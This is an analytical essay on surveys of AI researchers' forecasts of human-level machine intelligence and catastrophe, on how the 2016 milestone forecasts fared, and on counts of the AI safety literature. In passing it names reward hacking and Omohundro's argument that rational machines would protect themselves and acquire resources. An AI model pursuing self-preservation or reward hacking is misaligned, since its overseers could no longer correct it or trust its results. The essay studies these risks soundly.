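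The means also give no sign that researchers became less worried. The 2019 respondents gave "extremely bad" a mean of 7 per cent, the same as the pooled figure for the two technical groups that Müller and Bostrom polled in 2012–13. The means for the two bad outcomes together were 23 per cent in 2019 and about 20 per cent in the earlier poll, though this comparison is rough because the samples and definitions differ. Overall, there is little evidence that worry really fell between 2016 and 2019, and the figures for those years are best treated as measures of much the same opinion.

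### Two per cent and 7 per cent from the same answers

The 2019 results contain a median of 2 per cent and a mean of 7 per cent for the same outcome, and the gap between them reveals something about the people who answered. At least half of them gave 2 per cent or less. Even if everyone in this lower half had given exactly 2, they would have contributed only 1 percentage point to the overall mean. The upper half must have contributed the other 6. If *m* is the upper half's average, then

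$$7 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \ge 12$$

The more worried half of the researchers therefore gave an average of at least 12 per cent (or 11, allowing for rounding).

The median conceals how much the respondents disagreed. If 20 of 100 people gave catastrophe a probability of zero, 31 gave it 2 per cent, 29 gave it 5 and 20 gave it 25, the median would be 2 per cent and the mean about 7, as in the survey. The median would be the same if all 100 had answered 2 per cent. Among the real answers, Zhang and colleagues found that 11 per cent of respondents gave the two good outcomes a combined probability of 100 per cent.

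The median would still be 2 per cent if everyone above it had doubled their estimate, so it is almost useless for judging whether anyone in the field was seriously worried.

### More people wanted safety research

Demand for safety research seemed to rise even as the median estimate for catastrophe fell. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that 68 per cent of respondents to the same 2019 survey wanted AI safety prioritised more than it was, compared with 47 per cent in 2016.

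The definition of AI safety had also changed. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues described it as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions", which few engineers would be likely to oppose. The 2016 definition contrasted safety with capabilities and included existential risk among its examples. Zhang and colleagues caution that the different definitions may have driven the increase. Some of it may still be real, but it is not possible to tell from the survey how much.

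Other answers suggest that many respondents were thinking of nearer-term problems. Asked which issues companies and governments needed to manage carefully over the next ten years, respondents gave the highest scores to bias in criminal justice, the safety of autonomous vehicles, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. They gave less weight than the American public did to "value alignment", which the survey defined as AI systems being "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". A researcher could therefore put the probability of catastrophe at 2 per cent, or zero, and still want much more safety research.

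### How wording moved the dates

In neither survey did the researchers check whether a different wording would have changed the 5 per cent or the 2. For timelines, Grace and colleagues did run such checks in 2016, by giving different versions of the question to random groups. The effects were very large. These are the median answers, as AI Impacts gives them:

| What respondents had to estimate | Asked directly about HLMI | Asked about occupations first, then all labour |
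|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | |
| Chance within 50 years | | 3% |

Start with the people who were asked directly about HLMI. Some had to name the number of years until HLMI had a 50 per cent chance of existing, and their median answer was 40. In other words, half of them thought HLMI at least as likely as not within 40 years. Others had to give the chance that HLMI would exist within 40 years. If they held the same beliefs, half of them should have answered 50 per cent or more. Their median was 30 per cent. (The researchers had meant to ask about 50 years, and a typing error produced the 40 that makes the comparison so direct.)

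Respondents who saw the occupations version estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and estimated when all occupations would be automatable. Their median for this "full automation of labour" was 90 years, while the other group's median for HLMI was 40. These estimates are inconsistent, because a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. The occupations group also put the automation of AI research at 50 years, ten years after the other group expected HLMI.

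At 20 years the gap is even wider. People asked directly gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance, while those who had just thought about occupations gave full automation a 0.01 per cent chance. Picturing a surgeon, and then the hardest job they could think of, probably made people notice obstacles that are easy to overlook when the question only mentions "every task". It is equally possible that the list of jobs made them too pessimistic, because it is easy to confuse whether a machine could do a job with whether society would let it. Neither version of the question is clearly the better guide to what respondents believed. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on whether asking for years or for probabilities gives more accurate answers, so they averaged the two.

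The effect appeared again in 2019, when asking for years instead of probabilities made the expected wait for HLMI about 43 per cent shorter. Zhang and colleagues reported a 57 per cent reduction, but their coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale, and $e^{-0.57}$ is about 0.57, so the wait was 57 per cent as long.

Wording even affected the apparent direction of change over the three years. Of the 49 people whose forecasts could be matched, 27 gave years both times, and their median time until a 50 per cent chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40. The other 22 gave probabilities, and their median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22 per cent to 10, suggesting that they now expected it much later. The groups were small, and only the second change was larger than chance would readily explain.

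These results also matter for the estimates of danger. The effect of question wording suggests that researchers worked out their answers on the spot, using whatever the question brought to mind, rather than reporting probabilities they had already settled on. They had no more practice at estimating the chance of human extinction than at predicting when HLMI would arrive, so the 5 per cent might well have been 1 or 15 if the question had first asked them to describe how a catastrophe could happen.

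### Walsh and Gruetzemacher

Two other surveys from these years asked similar people about dates and automation. Neither asked how likely a catastrophe was.

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, surveyed 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics researchers and 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. The median year for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI was 2061 for the AI researchers, 2065 for the roboticists and 2039 for the readers. Grace and colleagues called Walsh's question "almost identical" to theirs and took the similar dates as a sign that their own result, 2057, held outside machine learning. But Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's looser definition of HLMI. His experts gave slightly later dates for a less demanding milestone, so either they were more cautious than the machine-learning researchers or neither group paid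 much attention to the definition.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, approached people at random at three conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They avoided terms such as HLMI and asked when AI systems could do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do 90 per cent of these tasks within 25 years, and the same chance that it could do 99 per cent within 50 years. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on whether a definition requires AI to do most, almost all or all tasks. People at the conference on human-level AI expected earlier dates than the others and were more certain of them, much like the general-AI enthusiasts in the poll of 2012–13.

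### From three answers to one curve

The medians above come directly from the survey answers, but producing the headline dates in the papers takes two more steps.

Each respondent supplied three points, such as a 10 per cent chance in 15 years, 50 per cent in 40 and 90 per cent in 100. Grace and colleagues turned each person's points into a smooth curve, which gives the probability that HLMI will exist by any year *t*. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*:

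$$F_i(t) = \int_0^t \frac{x^{k_i-1}e^{-x/\theta_i}}{\Gamma(k_i)\,\theta_i^{k_i}}\,dx$$

For each person *i*, a computer picks the shape and scale that bring the curve as close as possible to the three answers, by making the sum of the squared gaps as small as it can. Grace and colleagues then averaged the heights of everyone's curves at each year:

$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(t)$$

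In the 2016 survey, respondents' combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 9 years and a 50 per cent chance within 45. For full automation of labour, it was a 50 per cent chance within 122 years. The combined forecast is the average of individual respondents' probabilities, so if three people gave HLMI a 90, 20 and 10 per cent chance by 2036, the combined chance by that year would be 40 per cent.

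In 2019 Zhang and colleagues drew a single curve from the median of respondents' shapes and the median of their scales, instead of averaging the curves. Applying this method to the 2016 answers moved the 50 per cent date only slightly, from about 2061 to 2058, but changed the early part of the curve a lot. Averaging gives a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by about 2025, while the median method gives 2 per cent by that year and reaches 10 per cent only in 2032. Zhang and colleagues preferred medians partly because they are less affected by outliers, in this case people with very short timelines. Those people's answers may, however, be of most interest to someone planning for an early surprise.

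By the median method, the new respondents in 2019 gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2060, so timelines had barely changed in three years. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant relation between when respondents expected HLMI and how good or bad they expected it to be.

Neither method can represent a person who thinks HLMI may never come, because a gamma curve always rises to 100 per cent eventually. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, 15 of the 164 respondents gave at least one answer so remote that it amounted to "never". In Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll, according to Walsh, a quarter of the 80 fellows who replied said that superintelligence would never arrive.

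### The four-fifths who did not reply

About four in five of the researchers contacted in 2016 did not take part, and the proportion was similar in 2019. If the people who replied were unusually interested in the dangers of AI, the results would exaggerate the field's concern.

Hiding the topic in the invitation reduced selection bias, because recipients could not decide whether to open the survey based on their views on HLMI. They could still leave once they saw the questions. In 2019, 524 people answered at least one question, but 214 of them skipped the forecasting questions. We do not know whether they were bored, short of time or, like Hubert Dreyfus in the earlier poll, opposed to the exercise.

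In 2016 Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of 399 non-respondents. The non-respondents had 65 per cent more citations on average (4,528 against 2,741), had been in the field longer (11.1 years against 8.6) and included nearly twice the proportion of women (10 per cent against 5). Grace and colleagues described these differences as small, which understates them. Respondents in 2019 were also less cited than non-respondents and more likely to be doctoral students, so both surveys lean towards junior researchers.

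Non-response probably did little to distort the timeline forecasts. Grace and colleagues found that neither citations nor seniority predicted when people expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but where they had studied as undergraduates did. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI within 30 years for those who had studied in Asia and within 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Similar shares of respondents (31 per cent) and non-respondents (34 per cent) had studied in Asia. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recruited people face to face and got complete answers from 40 per cent of those who gave an e-mail address, about twice the response rate of the conference surveys. Their median forecast for AI to be able to perform 99 per cent of tasks was still 50 years.

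Grace and colleagues tested whether seniority and citations predicted the dates respondents gave, but did not report a similar test for the outcome question, so their test does not settle the matter for answers about danger. Researchers' interest in the subject is also harder to look up than their citation counts. In 2016, 39 per cent of those asked said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when HLMI would be developed. That seems high for people whose daily work was on narrower problems, but nobody knows what the non-respondents would have said.

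A median of 5 per cent means that at least half the respondents, or about 176 people, gave an "extremely bad" outcome, one on the scale of human extinction, a probability of 5 per cent or more. If all 1,282 researchers who did not reply would have answered zero, the median for all 1,634 would be zero, but those 176 would still make up about 11 per cent of the total. Non-response could therefore overturn the claim that the typical researcher was worried, but if the respondents meant what they wrote, it could not reduce the number who were worried to a handful.

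AI Impacts asked conference authors the outcome question again in 2022 and 2023, and the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 per cent both times. Between the two surveys, the combined forecast for a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) became 13 years earlier, moving to 2047.

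## How the researchers' 2016 forecasts turned out

Nobody can score the forecasts for HLMI yet, because most of the dates are decades away. But respondents to the 2016 survey also predicted when AI would manage 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to winning at poker, and many of those dates have passed. Each respondent saw four tasks picked at random, so each forecast comes from 24 to 52 people, split between two wordings of the question.

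### What a median of ten years claims

Grace and colleagues asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year". They told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to do so. A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible and suggests that it became feasible some months earlier. The lack of a demonstration is much weaker evidence that a task is not feasible, because labs may not have tried it.

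If the median answer for a 50 per cent chance is ten years, the middle respondent thought the task was as likely to become feasible before mid-2026 as after. Success in year 3 or year 20 is compatible with that belief, so no single result can refute it. Such forecasts can be tested by checking, across many tasks, whether about half are done by their median dates.

Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, judged which of the 32 tasks an AI system had publicly performed by February 2023. He tested the forecasts at 5.5 years, to allow for the year that a laboratory might need to build a system. Eight tasks had median forecasts of 5.5 years or less, and four of them had happened. That is a good result but a weak test, because even if each task had only a 30 per cent chance of happening, four or more of the eight would happen about one time in five.

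### Ten of the milestones

The waits below are the medians AI Impacts lists for respondents who named the year when the chance would reach 50 per cent. The exception is translation, where 8 years is the paper's combined figure for both question wordings and the comparable median is 7. The 2023 verdicts come from Levermore and from the essayist Scott Alexander, who graded the same list in *Through a Glass Darkly* a few months after Levermore.

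| Task | Median wait (years) | Even chance by | Best evidence of the outcome | Against the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 2019 | Met in 2019 | On time |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 4 | 2020 | Unmet in 2023; general models well behind a human in 2025 | At least 3 years late |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 5 | 2021 | Close in 2019; unmet in 2023 | At least 2 years late |
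| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.5 | Late 2021 | Unmet in 2023 | At least a year late |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 7 | 2023 | Met around early 2023; exact date disputed | On time |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | 8 | 2024 | Unmet in 2023 | Unclear |
| Write simple Python programs | 10 | 2026 | Met in 2021 | 5 years early |
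| Write a novel good enough for the bestseller list | 30 | 2046 | Unmet in 2023 | Not yet due |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 35 | 2051 | Met in 2025, on a past paper | About 25 years early |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 50 | 2066 | Disputed in 2026 | About 40 years early, if met |

The verdicts on laundry, translation and the novel are three years old, so they give only a minimum for any delay. A scorer in late 2026 would probably count translation as achieved, because the comparison is with someone who speaks both languages but has no skill at translating, not with a professional. The survey asked for a novel "good enough" to make the *New York Times* list, but Alexander's table requires an actual bestseller, which also takes a publisher and some luck.

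Levermore and Alexander disagree about only one of the 32 tasks, the school essay. Levermore counted it as unmet in February 2023. A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a copy of his post on the forum LessWrong, gave an essay by the model GPT-3.5 a 5 or perhaps a 6, which is not a high grade. Levermore replied that GPT-4 probably met the standard and that OpenAI seemed to have finished developing its abilities by his cut-off date, though the public first saw it in March. If so, the task was already feasible in February by the survey's definition, but not by Levermore's own rule, which required publicity.

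In 2019 Zhang and colleagues removed this ambiguity by asking when milestones would be "achieved and made public". Forecasts worded this way are easier to score, but they depend on what laboratories will choose to do and announce as well as on what they can do.

The largest errors are in mathematics. Respondents gave AI a 5 per cent chance of matching the best Putnam entrants within ten years. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that a model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human entrant scored 90. The problems had been public for most of a year by then, so this was not quite the same test that the students sat.

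The forecast for publishable theorems is harder to judge. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported in June that the best model had solved 6 of 10 previously unseen problems and still fell short of top mathematicians. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many included proofs that a computer can check line by line, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The survey's wording also requires the machine to come up with the theorems itself and to work "routinely and autonomously". Even if the manuscripts are rejected on those grounds, 2066 would be hard to defend as the year by which AI has an even chance of meeting the survey's definition.

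### Early in language, late in games

By Alexander's count, AI achieved five tasks besides Python in 2021 or 2022, ahead of their median date of 2026: transcribing speech, answering open-ended factual questions, answering questions that have no definite answer, explaining a program's moves in a game, and making a video of a scene from a new angle. Most of these involve language. Telephone banking was an exception, since its median date was 2022 and neither scorer counted it as met.

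The late tasks are mostly games and physical work. Respondents were most confident about Angry Birds, in which players knock down towers with a catapult, and gave AI a 90 per cent chance of beating the best players within ten years. According to TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*, people were still undefeated in 2017. In *DeepPHY* (2025), which tested 17 general models that take in images and text, the best model cleared 41 per cent of levels, compared with 65 per cent for a human player and 18 per cent for random play. These models were not built for the game and the human was not a champion, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether AI can beat the best players.

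The StarCraft milestone came closer to being met. Vinyals and colleagues (2019) reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that DeepMind's program ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. It still did not outperform the very best players, and it received data from the game rather than the video of the screen that the survey had specified.

Some of these delays may reflect a lack of interest. A well-funded laboratory that spent a year on Angry Birds might well have succeeded, in which case the task was feasible all along and the forecast was right. Lack of interest is a less likely explanation for laundry, because a robot that folded clothes as fast as a shop employee would be worth a lot of money.

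### How good the forecasts were

Levermore summarised the record with a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability *p* given to each event and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the survey, with 10 per cent as the minimum. That put 24 tasks at 10 per cent, seven at 50 and one, poker, at 90. Six of the 24 had happened, and so had poker. The seven at 50 per cent add the same amount whether they happened or not, so

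$$B = \frac{6(0.9)^2 + 18(0.1)^2 + 7(0.5)^2 + (0.1)^2}{32} \approx 0.21$$

He estimated that the researchers had expected AI to achieve about 9 of the 32 tasks by then, and he counted 10 that it had achieved. The forecasts would have scored worse if every predicted wait had been 1.2 or 1.5 times longer or shorter. So in 2016 the researchers judged the overall pace of progress over the next six years rather well.

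The evidence that they knew which tasks would come first is thinner. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random and got a much worse score, 0.31. But that was a single shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Someone who had answered 31 per cent for every task would also have scored 0.21. That person would have had to guess the right total in advance, but would have needed no idea which tasks were easy. (Levermore's rounding also works against the researchers, as he points out.)

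Alexander compared the median forecast dates with the years in which the milestones were reached and found the researchers "just right", with six milestones reached early and six late. His 2023 count favoured early arrivals, because a task forecast for 2026 could already count as early but not yet as late. Nine tasks with that date had still not been achieved.

Alexander's more damaging evidence comes from the 2022 survey, in which the same kind of researcher answered the same questions. The median respondent expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019. For five tasks that Alexander's judges thought ChatGPT could do when it appeared three months after the survey, the median forecasts were four to ten years away. If the same method failed this badly six years later, some of the success of the 2016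 forecasts was probably luck.

How accurate the forecasts look also depends on how the survey question was worded. The median answers from respondents asked for probabilities add up to about 13 tasks by mid-2026. Interpolating linearly between the median answers from those asked for years gives about 18. If the actual count were 15, the researchers would look too cautious on the first wording and too optimistic on the second.

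### Dates that stay the same distance away

Alexander suspects that people give a number of years that sounds reasonable, no matter when they are asked. He cites "Platt's Law", the observation that forecasters always put transformative AI about 30 years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the median task's expected date moved three years later, half the six years it would have moved if the predicted wait had stayed the same.

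The older evidence for this comes from Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950 and found that over a third predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years later. They also found that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Katja Grace later traced the second finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed, but the error does not affect the first finding.

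What it means is less clear. Published predictions are a skewed sample, because someone who expects AI in 20 years has more reason to announce it than someone who expects it in 200. A constant wait can also be perfectly rational. Suppose the hazard rate, the chance per year that AI arrives given that it has not arrived yet, is a constant *h*. The median wait from any starting point is then

$$t_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{h}$$

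With *h* at 3.5 per cent a year, the predicted wait for AI is 20 years in both 1960 and 2010. But this doesn't justify repeating the same forecast indefinitely. At that rate, the chance of going sixty years without AI is only 12 per cent, so forecasters should have lowered *h* and predicted a longer wait as the years passed without it.

In surveys of machine-learning researchers, the year by which the combined forecast gives HLMI a 50 per cent chance has moved earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a move from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian press report on the next survey, gives 2042 for answers collected in December 2024. The wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18. If it had stayed at 45 years, as the pattern would predict, the date would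 have moved to 2069.

### What the record can support

The milestones are evidence about how far to trust researchers' timelines. The short-term forecasts they made in 2016 were roughly right in total, but those made in 2022 were much too slow. Their longest forecasts, which most resemble the one for HLMI, have done worst so far. The Putnam result came about 25 years earlier than forecast, and the theorems may have come 40 years earlier. That is some reason to think the 2016 date for HLMI was too late. But the two results should count as little more than one surprise, because progress in one kind of mathematics helped with the other. HLMI also requires machines to do every physical task, and the forecast for laundry was too early.

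Alexander thinks the researchers surveyed in 2022 mostly predicted the same number of years until each milestone as in 2016. But they moved the Putnam forecast 24 years earlier, to 2027, and the theorem-proving forecast 29 years earlier, to 2037. He treats these changes as outliers, though in hindsight they were among the best revisions anyone made.

Short-term accuracy also does not settle who is right about the long term, because people who agree about next year's test results can disagree by decades about what follows. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that their forecasts for 2025 were about equally accurate.

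None of this can score the 5 per cent that the median respondent in 2016 gave to an "extremely bad" outcome. That answer had no deadline, so it has not come due. A deadline would hardly help. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of extinction by 2050 at 5 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent. If humanity survives, the evidence favours the second by

$$\frac{0.999}{0.95} \approx 1.05$$

so an observer who had trusted them equally would now trust the optimist 51 per cent to 49. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to do the sum. A weather forecaster who says 5 per cent can be checked against hundreds of days, but there is only one history in which to observe human extinction.

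Accurate forecasts about poker and Python don't show that forecasts of danger will also be accurate, because danger depends on different things, such as whether people can control a capable machine and how governments and companies behave. Portfolio notes that the latest survey's figures for extinction and similar disasters are experts' estimates of an unprecedented risk, not calculations from observed frequencies.

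Researchers can at least score forecasts about steps on the way to a catastrophe. Epoch AI checked predictions about the danger ratings that OpenAI would give its own models, with mixed results. Forecasters who repeatedly get such steps wrong would deserve less trust about extinction, though even a perfect record would not guarantee that they are right about the last step.

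## Academic publications and collective statements

The growing literature on AI risk is some evidence that more people took the danger seriously, because writing a paper takes months, whereas a survey respondent can estimate the probability of human extinction in a few seconds. Estimates of the literature's size depend on who is counting, and for 2019 they range from 73 papers to almost 4,000.

### Dung beetles and human extinction

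To count the papers on a subject, one chooses a database, writes a query, and reads some of the hits to see how many are relevant. Suppose the query returns *H* hits, a share π of them is relevant, and the query finds a share ρ of all the relevant papers that exist. The true number of papers is then

$$N = \frac{H\pi}{\rho}$$

A researcher can estimate π by reading a sample of the hits. Estimating ρ is harder because it requires knowing about the papers the query missed. When 900 of 1,000 hits are relevant, the literature contains 900 relevant papers if the query found them all and 1,800 if it found half.

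The best-known count of this kind is a bar chart in Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. It uses search results from Scopus, a large database of academic work, to show how little attention scholars paid to human extinction compared with dung beetles, *Star Trek* and zinc oxalate. The bars have no numbers, but *Endgame Philosophy*, a book chapter critical of Bostrom's approach, gives the figures as 900 papers for dung beetles and fewer than 50 for human extinction.

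The chart shows little about AI. It would include a paper on controlling superintelligent machines only if the paper used the words "human extinction", and Bostrom acknowledged in a note that much academic work deals with individual risks.

*Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019) repeated the comparison on Google Scholar for work published since 2018. It found 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for human extinction. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" to the query raised the extinction count to 940, and adding asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts raised it to 1,180. Excluding citation-only entries reduced the dung beetle count to 1,080, fewer than for extinction. But in a sample of the papers, all the dung beetle results were about beetles, while many of the extinction results had nothing to do with threats to humanity.

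Even an accurate count would be a poor guide to what scholars think is important, because some topics are easier to study than others. According to the same post, a student can start work on dung beetles with a few traps and a nearby national park. Few classes cover human extinction, and there are few reliable methods for making progress on it.

### Thousands of papers, or fewer than a hundred

In *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic made the first serious attempt to count the AI safety literature. They wrote a separate query for each of about a dozen topics and adjusted the queries on Scopus until roughly 90 per cent of the hits they sampled were relevant. They then ran the same queries on Web of Science and Google Scholar, covering 1985 to 2019.

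They found a marked increase in research from 2015. The number of papers on AI ethics had grown steadily since 2003 and much faster since 2010, while there were very few on AI policy before 2018. They charted the yearly totals but did not print the numbers. They collected the data on 26 January 2020, when databases had probably not yet indexed all the papers from late 2019, so they may have underestimated growth in 2019.

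Most of this literature is not about losing control of advanced AI. Interpretability (making a program's decisions understandable to people) contributed the most to its growth. Research on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a program) also grew quickly. Juric and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to near-term uses in fields such as transport and medicine. *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most technical papers, with 249. Reward hacking (scoring well on an objective in a way its designer did not intend) and interruptibility (letting people switch a system off) were among the smallest topics. Juric and colleagues considered these two the most focused on the long term.

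The 90 per cent therefore does not mean that nine in ten papers were about catastrophe, since a list of papers on adversarial examples could be 90 per cent on topic even if nobody who wrote them worried about extinction. Juric and colleagues searched for "existential risk" together with "AI", but in the same query as "machine ethics" and "AI ethics", so their totals do not separate papers on existential risk from papers on ethics.

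Part of the difficulty is that engineers have long used "safety" to mean reliability. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review, cites work on aviation and hospital safety alongside *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Such a broad definition is reasonable for many purposes, but not for counting the researchers who feared advanced AI.

Riedel and Deibel used a much narrower definition in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (December 2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They included a paper only if concern about the safety of such AI had motivated it, and excluded it if someone would probably have written it without that concern. They found about 360 papers and books from 2016 to 2020 by organisations with a safety focus, or about 72 a year. The count includes work on forecasting and governance.

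Riedel and Deibel could not always tell what had motivated a paper. In the comments on *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a researcher pointed out that the database included one paper on the robustness of image recognition, which had co-authors at DeepMind, but left out another with the same first author, the same year and four times the citations. Riedel conceded that the database favoured safety organisations, since he and Deibel found papers mainly by writing to those organisations and searching the references of review articles. He thought they should probably drop both papers, because neither seemed to depend on worries about transformative AI.

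A count by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) is at the other extreme. For *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO researchers trained a program to recognise articles on anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, with the yearly number growing by 315 per cent over that period. Prominent topics included gender bias and algorithmic fairness.

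Those two numbers give rough yearly figures if growth was steady. Output in 2022 was 4.15 times that of 2017, so it grew by a factor of about $4.15^{1/5} \approx 1.33$ each year. A six-year total of 30,000 then implies about 2,200 articles in 2017, 2,900 in 2018 and 3,900 in 2019.

| Who counted | What they counted | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel | Technical papers by safety organisations, motivated by transformative AI | 73 |
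| Riedel and Deibel | The same, by anyone | 92 |
| Riedel and Deibel | The same, with blog posts and other web pages | 125 |
| ETO | Articles on any topic commonly linked to AI safety (estimate from steady growth) | About 3,900 |

The broad count is about forty times the narrow one. Even if Riedel and Deibel missed half the papers they were looking for, most of what others called AI safety research in 2019 had little to do with advanced AI.

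### Work that databases miss

The third row of the table matters because much early work on advanced AI never reached a journal. Juric and colleagues note that a considerable amount of interesting research appeared only as preprints (papers posted online without peer review) or on blogs, sometimes in the comments. They list eight general surveys of AI safety and cite four of them as preprints.

According to Timelines Wiki, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in 2018 that it would keep its work private by default. Its staff included some of the people most worried about AI, so the number of published papers could fall even as more such people worked on the problem.

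From 2016 a writer using the name Larks reviewed each year's research to help donors choose between organisations. *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* compares this work to a securities analyst's. In *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity*, Larks considers, much as Riedel and Deibel later did, whether researchers unconcerned about safety would have produced each paper anyway. That review concentrates on published articles and gives less attention to blog posts and conferences. Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* covers more informal work but barely touches interpretability and adversarial examples, the topics that dominate the broad counts. These reviews are good guides to what people in the field were reading, but neither Larks nor Shah aimed to produce a yearly total.

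### A larger share of a larger field

Any rise in safety papers also has to be compared with the rise in AI papers generally. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI research more than doubled between 2017 and 2022. If safety research grew 4.15-fold while the field at least doubled, the safety share grew at most $4.15/2 \approx 2.1$-fold. With steady growth in both, the share rose by no more than about a third between 2017 and 2019. Safety research made up about 2 per cent of AI research over the whole period, even on ETO's very broad definition.

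Changes in vocabulary can also look like growth in research. In 2012, someone studying how robots avoid accidents during training might have called the subject "safe reinforcement learning". In 2016, Amodei and colleagues called it "safe exploration", and Juric and colleagues later searched for that phrase. Once a term becomes fashionable, a search for it finds a larger share of the relevant work, so the count rises even if nobody does any more research.

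### What the papers argued

The main survey of the subject in 2014 was *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, published in the physics journal *Physica Scripta*. It summarised the argument that general AI could do catastrophic harm, then sorted the proposed responses into three groups. Society could regulate the research or give it up. Engineers could constrain a machine from outside, for example by confining it to an isolated computer. They could also design the machine not to want to do harm. The paper also considered the proposal to do nothing.

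The same year, Vincent Müller edited an issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* on the risks of general AI. The papers, which did not all agree, grew out of one of the 2012 Oxford conferences whose participants had given worried answers to his poll. Steve Omohundro argued that rational machines would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, and proposed building them in stages, each with provable limits. Miles Brundage argued that giving machines ethical principles would not be enough to guarantee good results for society, partly because ethics is unsettled.

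*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 preprint by Amodei and colleagues, presented AI safety as a set of ordinary machine-learning problems. The five problems were how to avoid side effects, prevent reward hacking, supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money, let it explore safely, and keep it reliable in conditions unlike its training. For each problem, the paper suggested experiments on existing systems. Researchers could work on these problems even if they were sceptical about superintelligence, which helps to explain the paper's success.

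*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), by Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter, collected the safety problems that different research groups had identified, such as specifying values correctly and building machines that accept correction, and surveyed the proposed solutions. It also covered forecasts of when AGI would arrive and the state of public policy.

These works mostly cover what could go wrong and what to do about it. Their existence doesn't show how likely the writers thought a catastrophe was, because someone can spend years on a problem with a 1 per cent chance of happening if the harm would be great enough.

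### The published sceptics

Some prominent researchers argued in print that worry about the risks of advanced AI was mistaken. Their publications also count towards the size of the literature, because a search for "superintelligence" and "risk" finds both rebuttals and warnings. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the online discussion *The Myth of AI* as broadly representative of the arguments against concern. Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* was a contribution to that discussion.

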